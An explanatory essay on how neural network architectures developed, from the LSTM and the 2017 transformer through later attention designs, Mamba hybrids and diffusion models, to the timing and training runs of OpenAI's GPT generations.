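Suppose the network is processing "it" in "The cat slept because it was tired". This short example uses invented numbers and only three of the words. Each of the three has a key of four numbers, and the query for "it" is (1, 1, 1, 1).

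| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | *e* to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| slept | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 10) |
| it | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (5, 5) |

The output for "it" is 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 10) + 0.090 × (5, 5), or (7.1, 2.9), which is mostly the value for "cat". Without the division by √4, "cat" would have had a weight of 0.867 instead of 0.665. Keys with more entries tend to produce larger scores, and softmax then gives nearly all the weight to one word. The slope of softmax is close to zero there, so learning slows, much as it does on the flat part of the logistic curve.

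The standard transformer computes attention eight times in parallel in each attention layer. Each of these "heads" has its own trained weights, so one might link pronouns to nouns while another links verbs to objects. A small feed-forward network then processes each word separately. Because the attention formula ignores word order, Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine waves to the numbers representing each word to mark its position.

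### Why parallel training mattered

A recurrent network cannot process the 100th word until it has processed the 99th, which leaves much of a graphics processor's capacity for parallel arithmetic unused. A transformer layer processes all 100 words at once. During training, the decoder can do this too, because the correct translation is already known and the software hides the later words from each position. The finished model still writes one word at a time.

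Google's engineers had to design their LSTM around this limitation. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) gave each of eight layers its own processor, so that one layer could process a word while the next was still processing an earlier one. They wanted more layers that read the sentence in both directions, but made only the bottom one bidirectional, because such a layer has to finish the whole sentence before the next can begin. Using them throughout would have left only two processors working at a time. They also complained that slow training held back experiments and therefore innovation.

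Self-attention also shortens the path of the error signal. Between the first and last of 100 words, the signal crosses about 100 steps in a recurrent network but only one in a self-attention layer, so it is far less likely to vanish. But self-attention compares every word with every other, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. Later designs try to avoid this growth.

Vaswani and colleagues compared their transformers with Google's LSTM system on English-to-German translation using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. The smaller transformer scored 27.3, compared with 24.6 for the LSTM, and used about one-seventh of the estimated computation. The larger one scored 28.4 with about the same computation as the LSTM.

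### Building the transformer

No public document records when the project began, but there are some clues. According to a note in the paper, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention and started the effort, and Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models. Uszkoreit had already co-written a paper in 2016 that used attention without a recurrent network. According to the *Financial Times* article *Transformers: the Google scientists who pioneered an AI revolution*, Noam Shazeer joined after overhearing Uszkoreit and Vaswani talking in a hallway, and a "months-long collaboration in 2017" followed.

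The paper came out on 12 June 2017, so that collaboration lasted at most about five and a half months. Counting from Uszkoreit's earlier work, the build probably took about a year or more. The account of the hallway meeting is weaker evidence than the dates of the papers, because the journalist relied on memories of an event that had since become famous, and chance meetings make good stories.

The paper lists eight equal contributors. Shazeer proposed the scaled attention formula and the multiple heads. Llion Jones wrote the first codebase, and Niki Parmar tested "countless model variants". Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez then replaced that code with a new library, tensor2tensor, which greatly improved the results and sped up the research, according to the paper's contribution note.

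The team trained its smaller model in 12 hours and its larger one in 3.5 days, each on one machine with eight graphics processors. The 3.5 days are about 2% of five and a half months, close to the share of time that training took in the Translate project.

Short runs also made it cheap to find out which parts of the design mattered. The paper lists 18 altered versions of the smaller model, some with components removed or reduced. These are some of the scores on a development set, a separate collection of sentences used for tuning:

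| Change to the smaller model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8 |
| One attention head instead of eight | 24.9 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 |
| Two layers instead of six | 23.7 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
| Learned position markers instead of sine waves | 25.7 |

Training all 18 versions of the transformer at 12 hours each would take nine days on one machine. If each had needed a week, as Google's production LSTM did, it would have taken more than four months. Faster training therefore shortened the transformer's development. None of the 18 versions restored recurrence, so the evidence that it was unnecessary comes from comparisons with other groups' systems, which differed in many other ways.

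The team seems to have kept improving the model until the last moment. The conference abstract of *Attention Is All You Need*, apparently written earlier, gives a score of 27.5 for a model with 165 million weights. The June version reports 28.4, and its large model has 213 million weights.

### The first adopters

Epoch AI dates OpenAI's GPT-1 to 1 June 2018 and Google's BERT to 11 October 2018. GPT-1 used the decoder half of the transformer and learned to predict the next token, while BERT used the encoder half and learned to fill in missing words. Both teams pretrained their models on large amounts of text and then adapted them to particular tasks, so within 16 months of the transformer's publication, its use had spread from translation to language tasks in general. Training took 30 days for GPT-1 and four days for the large version of BERT.

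Comparing 12 months with the LSTM's 18 years exaggerates the difference, because GPT-1 and BERT were research models, while the LSTM's date is for a product used by the public. Google's translation team was cautious about the transformer at first. In December 2017, Schuster still listed attention-only models under "What's next from research?", next to a rival design based on convolution. Google put BERT into its search engine in October 2019, so the transformer took at most 28 months to reach a major product, about an eighth of the time the LSTM took.

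As with backpropagation, the lag depends on the starting point. Schmidhuber's retrospective *Deep Learning* (2020) describes networks from 1990 and 1991 that learned sequential attention, and others from 1991 that he likens to some variants of the transformer. Counted from those networks, the lag is more than 25 years. But the adopters of 2018 used the 2017 design, which differs from the networks he describes.

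### Why the transformer spread faster

Open publication explains little of the difference. Hochreiter's thesis was in German, but anyone could read the LSTM paper from 1997. Vaswani and colleagues put their paper online about six months before the conference in December 2017. Although six months is a large part of a one-year lag, it would make little difference to a lag of 18 years.

Shared code probably helped more. "Attention Is All You Need" was released with a code library, tensor2tensor, so another team could start from a working model. Software had also improved in general. Schuster notes that the 2014 translation LSTM needed custom code, whereas his team used TensorFlow, Google's public machine-learning library. Still, an LSTM cell takes only a few equations, and a competent group could have programmed one in weeks. A shortage of code could therefore have delayed the LSTM by a year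 or two, but not by most of two decades.

Hardware explains much more of the delay. Epoch AI estimates that the 2014 translation LSTM needed 5.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. At a billion operations a second, which is generous for a 1997 workstation, that would take nearly 1,800 years. A speech recogniser with LSTM layers that Carnegie Mellon University published in 2015 needed only 1.9 × 10¹⁷ operations, or six years at the same speed. Using several faster machines together could have cut that to months well before 2015, so hardware explains the delay in translation well but the delay in speech only partly.

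The transformer did not have to wait for more computing power. By the same estimates, its large model took about one-eighth as much computation to train as the 2014 LSTM, and GPT-1 took about a third as much. Google could have trained either model in 2014 if someone had thought of the design.

The rest of the delay in speech has two likely causes. First, the LSTM of 1997 was incomplete. Google's 2015 voice search also relied on connectionist temporal classification, a training method that Alex Graves and colleagues published in 2006. It lets a network learn the order of sounds without labels marking when each one starts. Measured from 2006, the lag is nine years. Second, adopting the LSTM meant replacing parts of a pipeline that specialists had tuned for decades. The transformer, by contrast, could replace the LSTM in an encoder and decoder and use the same training sentences, method of splitting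 words and processors.

Bahdanau's attention reached Google Translate in the same launch as the LSTM, but only two years after publication, compared with 19 for the LSTM. Ideas published in the mid-2010s could therefore spread quickly even before the transformer existed, because by then researchers had the processors, data and software to try them. The LSTM's longer delay was due more to the lack of these in 1997 than to the LSTM itself.

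## Changes to the transformer since 2017

By late 2026 no fundamentally new architecture had displaced the transformer, but engineers had changed nearly every part of it. Some models now contain so little of the original attention that it is debatable whether they should still be called transformers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the design of their newest models, so most of the detailed evidence comes from Chinese companies that release their weights. One of them, DeepSeek, released four attention designs in 28 months, yet *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still says that its models "retain the Transformer" architecture.

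### Mixtures of experts

In the 2017 transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router, a small trained function that scores the experts for each token. Only the few with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs:

*y* = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + … + *g*ₙ*E*ₙ(*x*)

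Here *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *g*ᵢ is its weight, which is zero for every expert the router does not select. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for any one token. This reduces computation, but all 1.6 trillion parameters still have to fit in memory.

Noam Shazeer and colleagues published the idea in January 2017 as an addition to LSTMs, five months before the transformer paper, which Shazeer also co-wrote. Google tried it in transformers from 2020, but it became common in open models only after the French company Mistral released Mixtral in December 2023, about seven years after the idea was published. By 2025 the technique was ordinary. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* lists a model with 229.9 billion weights, 9.8 billion of them active, and calls several of its design choices fairly conventional.

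### DeepSeek's attention designs

When a transformer generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. It reads the whole cache for each new token. A common arrangement stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each for every token in every layer. At two bytes per number, that is 4,096 bytes per token per layer, so a model with 60 layers needs about 246 gigabytes for a text of a million tokens. DeepSeek says V4's cache is about 2% of this size, which would be about 5 gigabytes here.

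| Date | Paper or model | What the model reads for each new token | Saving claimed by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | V2 | a compressed record of every earlier token | cache 93.3% smaller than in its earlier 67-billion-weight model |
| February 2025 | Native Sparse Attention (paper only) | summaries, selected blocks and recent tokens | up to 11.6 times faster writing at 65,536 tokens |
| September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | the 2,048 most relevant tokens | prices at least 50% lower |
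| June 2026 (paper) | V4-Pro | compressed groups of tokens, plus recent tokens | 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache, at a million tokens |
| September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | compressed groups, with one cache serving several layers | a quarter of the previous generation's chip memory for the cache, an eighth of the disk space |

DeepSeek-V2 introduced multi-head latent attention, which shrinks the cache by storing one short list of numbers, *c*, for each token. A trained table *W* can turn *c* into a key when needed, but the software can skip that step. Because *q* · (*Wc*) = (*W*ᵀ*q*) · *c*, it can convert the query *q* once and compare the result directly with the stored lists. The model still compares each new token with every earlier one.

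*Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao et al., 2025) also reduced the number of comparisons. Its model summarises overlapping blocks of 32 tokens, one starting every 16 tokens, so a text of 65,536 tokens has about 4,096 summaries. It uses the summaries' scores to choose 16 blocks of 64 tokens to read in full, which adds 1,024 tokens, and it always reads the latest 512. The total is 5,632 entries instead of 65,536, or 11.6 times fewer. The speedup in the table is estimated from this ratio. The measured speedups for the attention operation alone were 9.0 times for the forward pass and 6.0 times for backpropagation.

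Yuan and colleagues trained two models with 27 billion weights on the same text, one with full attention and one with their sparse attention. The sparse model did better on seven of nine general tests, with an average score of 0.456 against 0.443. Because the difference is small and they trained only one model of each kind, the result is stronger evidence that sparse attention doesn't reduce quality than that it improves it.

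DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp instead uses a small extra network, the "lightning indexer", to score every earlier token. The main attention reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, or about one in 64 in a text of 128,000 tokens. The indexer is trained to imitate the main attention's weights. Seven months before the model's release, Yuan and colleagues had reported that a similar scorer, trained the same way on a smaller model, did worse than their own design. They had also warned that selecting single tokens is inefficient on graphics processors.

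The likely reason is that DeepSeek was now converting a finished model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the engineers first froze all the existing weights and trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict which tokens the old attention weighted most heavily. Then they switched on the selection and trained everything together on another 944 billion tokens, about 3% of the amount they later used to pretrain V4-Pro. The change was small enough to make in a variant, without pretraining a new base model.

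The new sparse model scored about as well as its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus. In a comparison by The Decoder, both scored 85.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. The new model scored lower on a mathematics competition (83.6 against 86.1) but had a higher programming rating (2121 against 2046). DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half on the day of release. The cut is weak evidence that costs fell, because a company can choose to earn less. But the cost per token must have fallen for long texts, because the main attention now does a fixed amount of work per token. The indexer still scores every earlier token, but with far less arithmetic.

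V4 combined the two approaches. It compresses groups of tokens into single entries and alternates between two kinds of layer. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes the smaller V4-Flash, in which 21 layers use an indexer to pick 512 entries and 20 layers read a whole cache with one entry for every 128 tokens. Both kinds also read the most recent tokens uncompressed. Part of the saving comes from storing numbers with fewer bits rather than from changing the architecture.

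V4.1-Flash, released on 10 September 2026, replaced this attention again. *DeepSeek V4.1重回国产一哥*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes the model as a transformer of 40 layers in two halves, with most of a prompt passing through only the first 20. The second half uses the output of layer 20. DeepSeek (2026) claims that the cache is now 437 times smaller than in its first model. Franzen (2026) reported on the technology news site VentureBeat that early outside tests gave clearer evidence of lower cost than of a lead in ability.

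DeepSeek released a public sparse model, V3.2-Exp, seven months after the Native Sparse Attention paper. V4, the first main version to combine compression with selection, came at most 16 months after the paper. The transformer took up to 28 months to reach Google's search engine, and the LSTM took 18 years to reach voice search. The comparison is skewed in DeepSeek's favor because most of the paper's authors worked there, including its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and nobody else had to be persuaded. The Chinese developer Z.ai used DeepSeek's sparse attention in GLM-5 in February 2026, less than five months after V3.2-Exp. Z.ai could do this partly because DeepSeek had published the code. Raschka, in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, thinks the company released the experimental model early to give others time to adapt their software.

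### MiniMax's reversal

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used linear attention, which takes less compute, in most layers of MiniMax-Text-01 (January 2025) and full attention in the rest. It switched to full attention throughout for M2, released that October. MiniMax (2025) explained in *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the hybrid had looked just as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, and that small trial models had confirmed this. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to combine facts from several places.

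The engineers built a test for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. They did not know whether the test would predict performance in an even larger model, and finding out would have required the computing power they were trying to save. Linear attention was also more sensitive to rounding errors, and the software for running it was less mature.

MiniMax also tried to convert a model to sliding-window attention, which reads only the most recent tokens, by continuing its pretraining. The converted model performed worse as texts grew longer. MiniMax's explanation is that the parts of a network that retrieve distant information form early in pretraining and hardly change afterwards. DeepSeek had successfully converted a model only weeks before. A plausible reason for the different results is that a sliding window discards distant tokens whatever they contain, whereas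 DeepSeek's indexer had learned to find the ones that the existing network already used.

MiniMax published no scores with its account, so outsiders cannot judge how large the deficit was. The account is more credible because MiniMax was criticizing its own earlier product. It also weakens DeepSeek's evidence of equal quality, because the same kind of test had not revealed the problem at MiniMax.

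MiniMax's post described efficient attention as unready and still under development, but many readers concluded that it had failed. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (tscholak, 2025), written by a researcher who was building hybrids himself, objected that MiniMax had not claimed this. In May 2026 the company's head of research and development posted a diagram of a new sparse attention, which most observers took to be the design of the next model, M3. The claimed gains at a million tokens were 9.7 times faster reading and 15.6 times faster writing (*MiniMax Goes Sparse*, 2026). The company had thus changed its attention twice in 16 months, and the return to full attention had lasted less time than the efficient design before it.

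### Linear attention and Mamba

Sparse attention skips most comparisons. Linear attention avoids them altogether by dropping the softmax. Without it, the output for token *t* is the sum of (*q*ₜ · *k*ₛ)*v*ₛ over all earlier tokens *s*, and the query can move outside the sum. The model then needs only a running table:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *k*ₜ*v*ₜᵀ, with output *q*ₜ*S*ₜ

The table stays the same size however long the text is, so a text twice as long takes twice as much computation instead of four times as much. In effect, this is a recurrent network that updates its memory by addition, as the LSTM does.

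State-space layers are close relatives. In a simplified form with single numbers, the state changes by *h*ₜ = *a*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ*x*ₜ. In Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023, *a* and *b* depend on the current token, so the layer can keep some items and forget others. An LSTM can do that too, but its steps have to run in order. Mamba's don't, because two steps combine into one of the same form:

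*a*₂(*a*₁*h* + *b*₁*x*₁) + *b*₂*x*₂ = (*a*₂*a*₁)*h* + (*a*₂*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂)

A graphics processor can combine steps 1 and 2 while it combines steps 3 and 4, then join the pairs, and so on. It can process 1,024 steps this way in about ten rounds instead of 1,024. Mamba therefore avoids the sequential processing that had made recurrent networks slow to train.

The weakness of state-space models is their fixed-size memory. A transformer can look up a telephone number from 100,000 tokens earlier because the digits are still in its cache, while a state-space model can recall it only if the digits have stayed in its memory through all the later text. Most developers therefore combine the two designs. AI21 Labs released Jamba, which has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, in March 2024, four months after the Mamba paper. The Technology Innovation Institute tried Mamba without attention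 in Falcon Mamba 7B in August 2024 and brought attention back nine months later in Falcon H1. Tencent put a hybrid into its Hunyuan service in February 2025. IBM followed with Granite 4.0 in October 2025 and Nvidia with Nemotron 3 that December, two years after the Mamba paper.

Alibaba instead chose a method related to linear attention. Three out of four layers use it in Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, and the company kept this arrangement for its main Qwen3.5 models in February 2026.

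Mamba went into use faster than the transformer did, but it has spread more slowly. It had to compete with the transformer, which already trained in parallel and had years of specialised software behind it, and hybrids offer little advantage on short texts. Whether hybrids have displaced the transformer depends partly on the definition. Jamba, Granite 4.0 and Qwen3.5 are no longer transformers if a transformer must use attention in most of the layers that pass information between tokens. But if a successor must do without attention entirely, none is among the leading models.

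### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and guesses all of them at once, rather than adding one token at a time from left to right. It keeps the guesses with the highest probability, blanks out the others and repeats until the row is full. In training, a random share of the tokens in each text is hidden and the model learns to fill them in, much as BERT did.

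If such a model needs 20 rounds to produce 100 tokens, it processes 2,000 positions, while an ordinary model with a cache processes only 100 new ones. The model that works in rounds can still finish sooner, because a graphics processor serving one user handles 100 positions almost as quickly as one position. The extra arithmetic adds more time on a busy server, where requests from many users already use the chip's full capacity.

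In February 2025, researchers at Renmin University of China and Ant Group presented LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights that was competitive with Meta's Llama 3 of the same size. That month the start-up Inception Labs announced Mercury, which generated more than 1,000 tokens a second on a standard data-centre chip. Google showed an experimental Gemini Diffusion in May. In 2026 diffusion still appeared to be used mainly for fast output, and DeepSeek's and MiniMax's main models continued to generate text from left to right. Even a complete switch to diffusion would not have ended the transformer's dominance, because LLaDA is itself a transformer, changed only to let each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

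### How much each change contributed

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that better methods made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They defined the gain from a new method as a function *f* of computation. If the old method needs computation *C* to reach a certain performance, the new one needs *C* ÷ *f*(*C*).

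Researchers took a small modern transformer and undid one improvement at a time. Most of these removals made little difference. They then undid four post-2017 changes together, including the newer way of marking word positions. Multiplying the four separate effects predicted a 3.43-fold gain, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. They compare this to a modern car with a Model T engine, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't match. Tests that remove one part at a time can therefore exaggerate that part's importance.

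The move from LSTM to transformer behaved differently, because the gain grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformers. They measured the prediction error above an assumed minimum of 1.9 and fitted curves:

- LSTM: 39.7 × *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷
- transformer: 86.2 × *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁹³

Setting the transformer's error equal to the LSTM's gives an efficiency gain of roughly *C*⁰·²⁸ ÷ 4,200, where *C* is the number of operations. At 10¹⁶ operations, the transformer needs about a seventh of the LSTM's computation to reach the same error. Every tenfold increase in computation multiplies the advantage by 1.9, so at 10²³ operations, near the size of large recent training runs, the advantage is about 650-fold.

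Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate in this way to the largest models of 2025 and estimate a total gain of 21,400 times over an LSTM. They attribute a factor of 846 to the switch to an early transformer and a factor of nearly 10 to a better balance between the size of a network and the amount of training text. Because these gains multiply, they are easier to compare as doublings. The switch from the LSTM supplied 9.7 of the 14.4 doublings, or about two-thirds, the rebalancing supplied 3.3, and everything else, including mixtures of experts, supplied 1.4. For 2012 to 2023, the period of the earlier estimate, they account for a gain of 6,930 times.

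These totals depend on extending curves to at least 100,000 times as much computation as the experiments used. In a sensitivity analysis that starts from a lower estimate of 3,360 times for 2023, changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter gives results from 485 to 35,860 times. The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. The ranking of the causes is more reliable than the totals, because the switch and the rebalancing together supplied most of the gain in all the variations that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

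The study is much weaker evidence about the changes since 2017, because it measures the computation needed for training on passages of 128 tokens. Sparse attention and hybrids mainly save computation and memory when a finished model handles long texts, and in a passage of 128 tokens there is almost nothing for them to skip. The small gains suggest that none of the tested changes improved training as much as the transformer did. The results also show how progress can continue without new architectures, because the transformer's advantage grows each time developers build a larger model.

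### Are the gaps between new architectures shrinking?

Commonly cited milestones include the perceptron (1958), backpropagation (1986), the LSTM (1997), AlexNet (2012) and the transformer (2017). The gaps between them are 28, 11, 15 and 5 years, but four gaps are weak evidence of acceleration. The later gap is shorter in five of the six possible pairs, and 4 of the 24 possible orderings of the same numbers would show a decline at least that consistent. A straight line fitted to the gaps is no use for forecasting the next one, because it gives a length of minus 1.5 years.

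The list also mixes different things. Backpropagation is a training method, and AlexNet was a larger version of an architecture from the 1980s. Other choices give other trends:

| Milestones | Years | Finished gaps | Unfinished gap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The familiar list | 1958, 1986, 1997, 2012, 2017 | 28, 11, 15, 5 | 9 |
| New architectures only: perceptron, neocognitron, LSTM, transformer | 1958, 1980, 1997, 2017 | 22, 17, 20 | 9 |
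| The same with LeCun's digit reader, Bahdanau's attention and Mamba | 1958, 1980, 1989, 1997, 2014, 2017, 2023 | 22, 9, 8, 17, 3, 6 | 3 |

There is no clear trend in the gaps between major architectures. If we include smaller steps, the gaps seem to shrink again, but people remember more minor inventions from the last decade than from the 1960s, which alone makes recent gaps look shorter.

Leaving out the unfinished gap adds a bias in the same direction. A gap that began in 2017 can be counted by 2026 only if it lasted nine years or less, while one that began in 1958 could have lasted decades. Statisticians call an unfinished gap like this censored and treat its length so far as a minimum. By December 2026, the wait since the transformer had reached nine and a half years, almost twice the previous gap. If nothing replaces the transformer before 2033, the gap will be longer than every one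 in the familiar list except the first.

The gap since the transformer may also have ended already. Inventions are recognized as milestones only after they are adopted, and few people in 1998 would have named the LSTM as one. If Mamba's descendants take over in the 2030s, historians will probably date the change to 2023, six years after the transformer. A list drawn up in 2026 therefore can't show how quickly new architectures are arriving now.

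## OpenAI's GPT generations and the length of training runs

OpenAI's record of releases is easier to interpret than a list of milestones from the whole field. The company has announced six main versions of its GPT (generative pre-trained transformer) models since 2018. The intervals between them grew from eight months to almost three years, then shrank to 13 months. OpenAI has said much less about how long each version took to build, though GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 are partial exceptions.

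### Six generations in eight years

| Generation | Announced | Months since the previous one | New base model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 11 June 2018 | – | yes |
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 8.1 | yes |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 15.4 | yes |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 33.5 | yes |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 28.8 | apparently not |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 12.9 | probably, but OpenAI has not confirmed it |

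OpenAI's announcement of GPT-1 is dated 11 June, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, though Epoch AI's table of models gives a date ten days earlier. The date of GPT-2 is more uncertain. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would withhold the full model for fear of misuse and publish only a much smaller one. OpenAI released the full version that November. If GPT-2 is dated from that release, the first two intervals are 17 and 7 months instead of 8 and 15, and releases appear to speed up between GPT-1 and GPT-3 rather than slow down.

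OpenAI's GPT version numbers used to reflect how much computation went into training. *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, records an OpenAI researcher's remark that each whole number stood for a hundredfold increase. Epoch AI's estimates roughly agree. GPT-3 took about 17,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-1, or about 130 times per generation, and GPT-4 took 68 times as much as GPT-3. With GPT-4.5, OpenAI aimed for another factor of ten, which is half a step on this scale because two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one. When it came out, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, described it as the next order of magnitude, and the journalist Alex Kantrowitz then asked him why it wasn't GPT-5.

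A hundredfold increase takes time to prepare even if nothing goes wrong. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, calculated for *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, that a hundredfold increase every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year. An increase of that size every three years would require capacity to grow about fivefold each year. The long waits for GPT-4 and GPT-5 therefore don't necessarily mean that the engineers were working more slowly.

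### GPT-4

Training GPT-4 took only about three of the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The run lasted 90 to 100 days on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to leaked data reported by the newsletter Transformer. OpenAI's system card, the safety document accompanying the model, says that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. The run therefore probably began in about May, and OpenAI released the model about seven months after the run ended.

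According to its announcement, OpenAI spent two years before the run rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Microsoft. A first test of the new system produced GPT-3.5, and the engineers used the test to find and fix bugs.

OpenAI spent the seven months after the run on both testing and post-training, in which human ratings of the model's answers helped to shape its behaviour. Outside experts tried to make the model misbehave, and the company used what they found to adjust it again. Because the two activities alternated, the public record gives no separate length for either. The period between the end of the run and release was about twice as long as the run itself, so a developer that wanted to release such a model sooner could save more time by shortening this period than by buying faster chips.

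### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and discussed its development in a podcast that April. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary with quotations, reports that the project had begun "basically two years ago or so", when the team knew a large new computing cluster was coming. Work had started about a year before the training run. These rough dates put the start of the project in spring 2023, soon after GPT-4's release, and the start of the training run in spring 2024, which leaves ten or eleven months in total for the run, post-training and testing.

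The year of preparation included several very large trial runs. A change that improves a small model may not help a large one, so the team added new features in a planned order and checked whether each gain persisted as the models grew. Six to nine months before the run, the researchers and the engineers responsible for the computers began designing the model and the computing system together. No single cluster was large enough, so they had to train on several at once, which their software for GPT-4 could not do.

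OpenAI started the run with known problems, as it usually does with large runs. New hardware fails most often early in its life. The team's status tracker initially showed an estimate of about two years for training, which fell as the engineers fixed faults and improved the software.

One bug caused crashes only about once every hundred or thousand steps. The engineers voted on the likely cause, and the correct answer got the fewest votes. The cause was a simple summation function in PyTorch, a public machine learning library. Fixing it removed several faults that had seemed unrelated. With problems like this, even the developer cannot predict very well at the start of a run how long it will take.

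GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and "almost all of OpenAI's effort", according to Deciphr AI, although Business Insider applied the remark to GPT-4. In the podcast where the remark was made, Alex Paino, who led the pretraining work, guessed that five to ten people could now rebuild GPT-4. They would have the improved software and already know which choices work. The first team to reach a given level of ability spends most of its time on problems that a second team can skip. The second team would still need chips, but fewer of them. You estimates that Nvidia's later H100 chip is about three times as good as the A100, so around 8,300 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training run in the same time.

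A long project also risks being overtaken by better methods before it ends. Around September 2024, when GPT-4.5's run had probably been going for months, researchers found much more effective ways to use computation in post-training and used them to build "reasoning models", which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In You's view, OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic, which would have been a serious disappointment after two years of work.

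### GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5 followed GPT-4.5 after only five months. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the drop in compute to new post-training methods. It estimates that GPT-4.5 cost about $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the newer methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance from a base model that cost only $20 million, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. Developers were also spending more on experiments, so the whole project may not have become cheaper.

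OpenAI was also short of chips. It had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, by You's estimate. Continuing the old pattern would have required about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining and used roughly half of those chips for three months, while customers and researchers needed them too. The company could have waited another year for a larger model, but competitors were pressing it to release something better. On launch day its president, Greg Brockman, described pretraining, reinforcement learning and computation at the time of answering as multiplying one another, according to TBPN Digest's *Greg Brockman traces OpenAI's journey from GPT-1 to GPT-5* (2025). If they do, a developer can choose whichever is cheapest to increase.

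The gain in ability from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was still comparable to the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Epoch AI notes that this length grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Given the time between releases, it doubled on average every 6.5 months in the first step and every 6.2 months in the second. By this measure, progress continued at about the same speed even though GPT-5 did not follow the old rule about computation.

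It is less certain whether GPT-5 had a new base model. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that it did not, but the article doesn't attribute that description to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reported that the company released GPT-5.5, codenamed "Spud", on 23 April 2026.

If The Next Web is right, the base models since 2023 form a different series from the generations. It also includes GPT-4o of May 2024, which OpenAI described as a single new model trained on text, images and sound:

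| Base model | Released | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 14 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 14 |

OpenAI may have trained other base models without disclosing them. But this evidence suggests that new base models were arriving no faster in early 2026 than in 2024, even though the company's releases overall had become much more frequent.

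GPT-6 Astra may have changed that. It appeared only four months after GPT-5.5, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that it came from the company's largest training run yet. Brockman said the run was the first to use more than 100,000 graphics processors, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. A run that large suggests a new base model, but OpenAI could also have spent much of the computation on training an existing one further. The company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions years of research and heavy investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but not how long the run lasted or whether the base model was new.

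### How long training runs last

Epoch AI found that training runs for notable models, excluding those fine-tuned from an existing base, have grown in length by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010, doubling every 3.8 years. For leading language models since 2020, it estimates a factor of 1.4 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5, which means run length doubles every 2.1 years. The language model estimate covers 38 models, each among the five that had used the most computation when it was released.

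These are some of the language models in Epoch AI's table:

| Model | Published | Training time (days) | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 30 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 64 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
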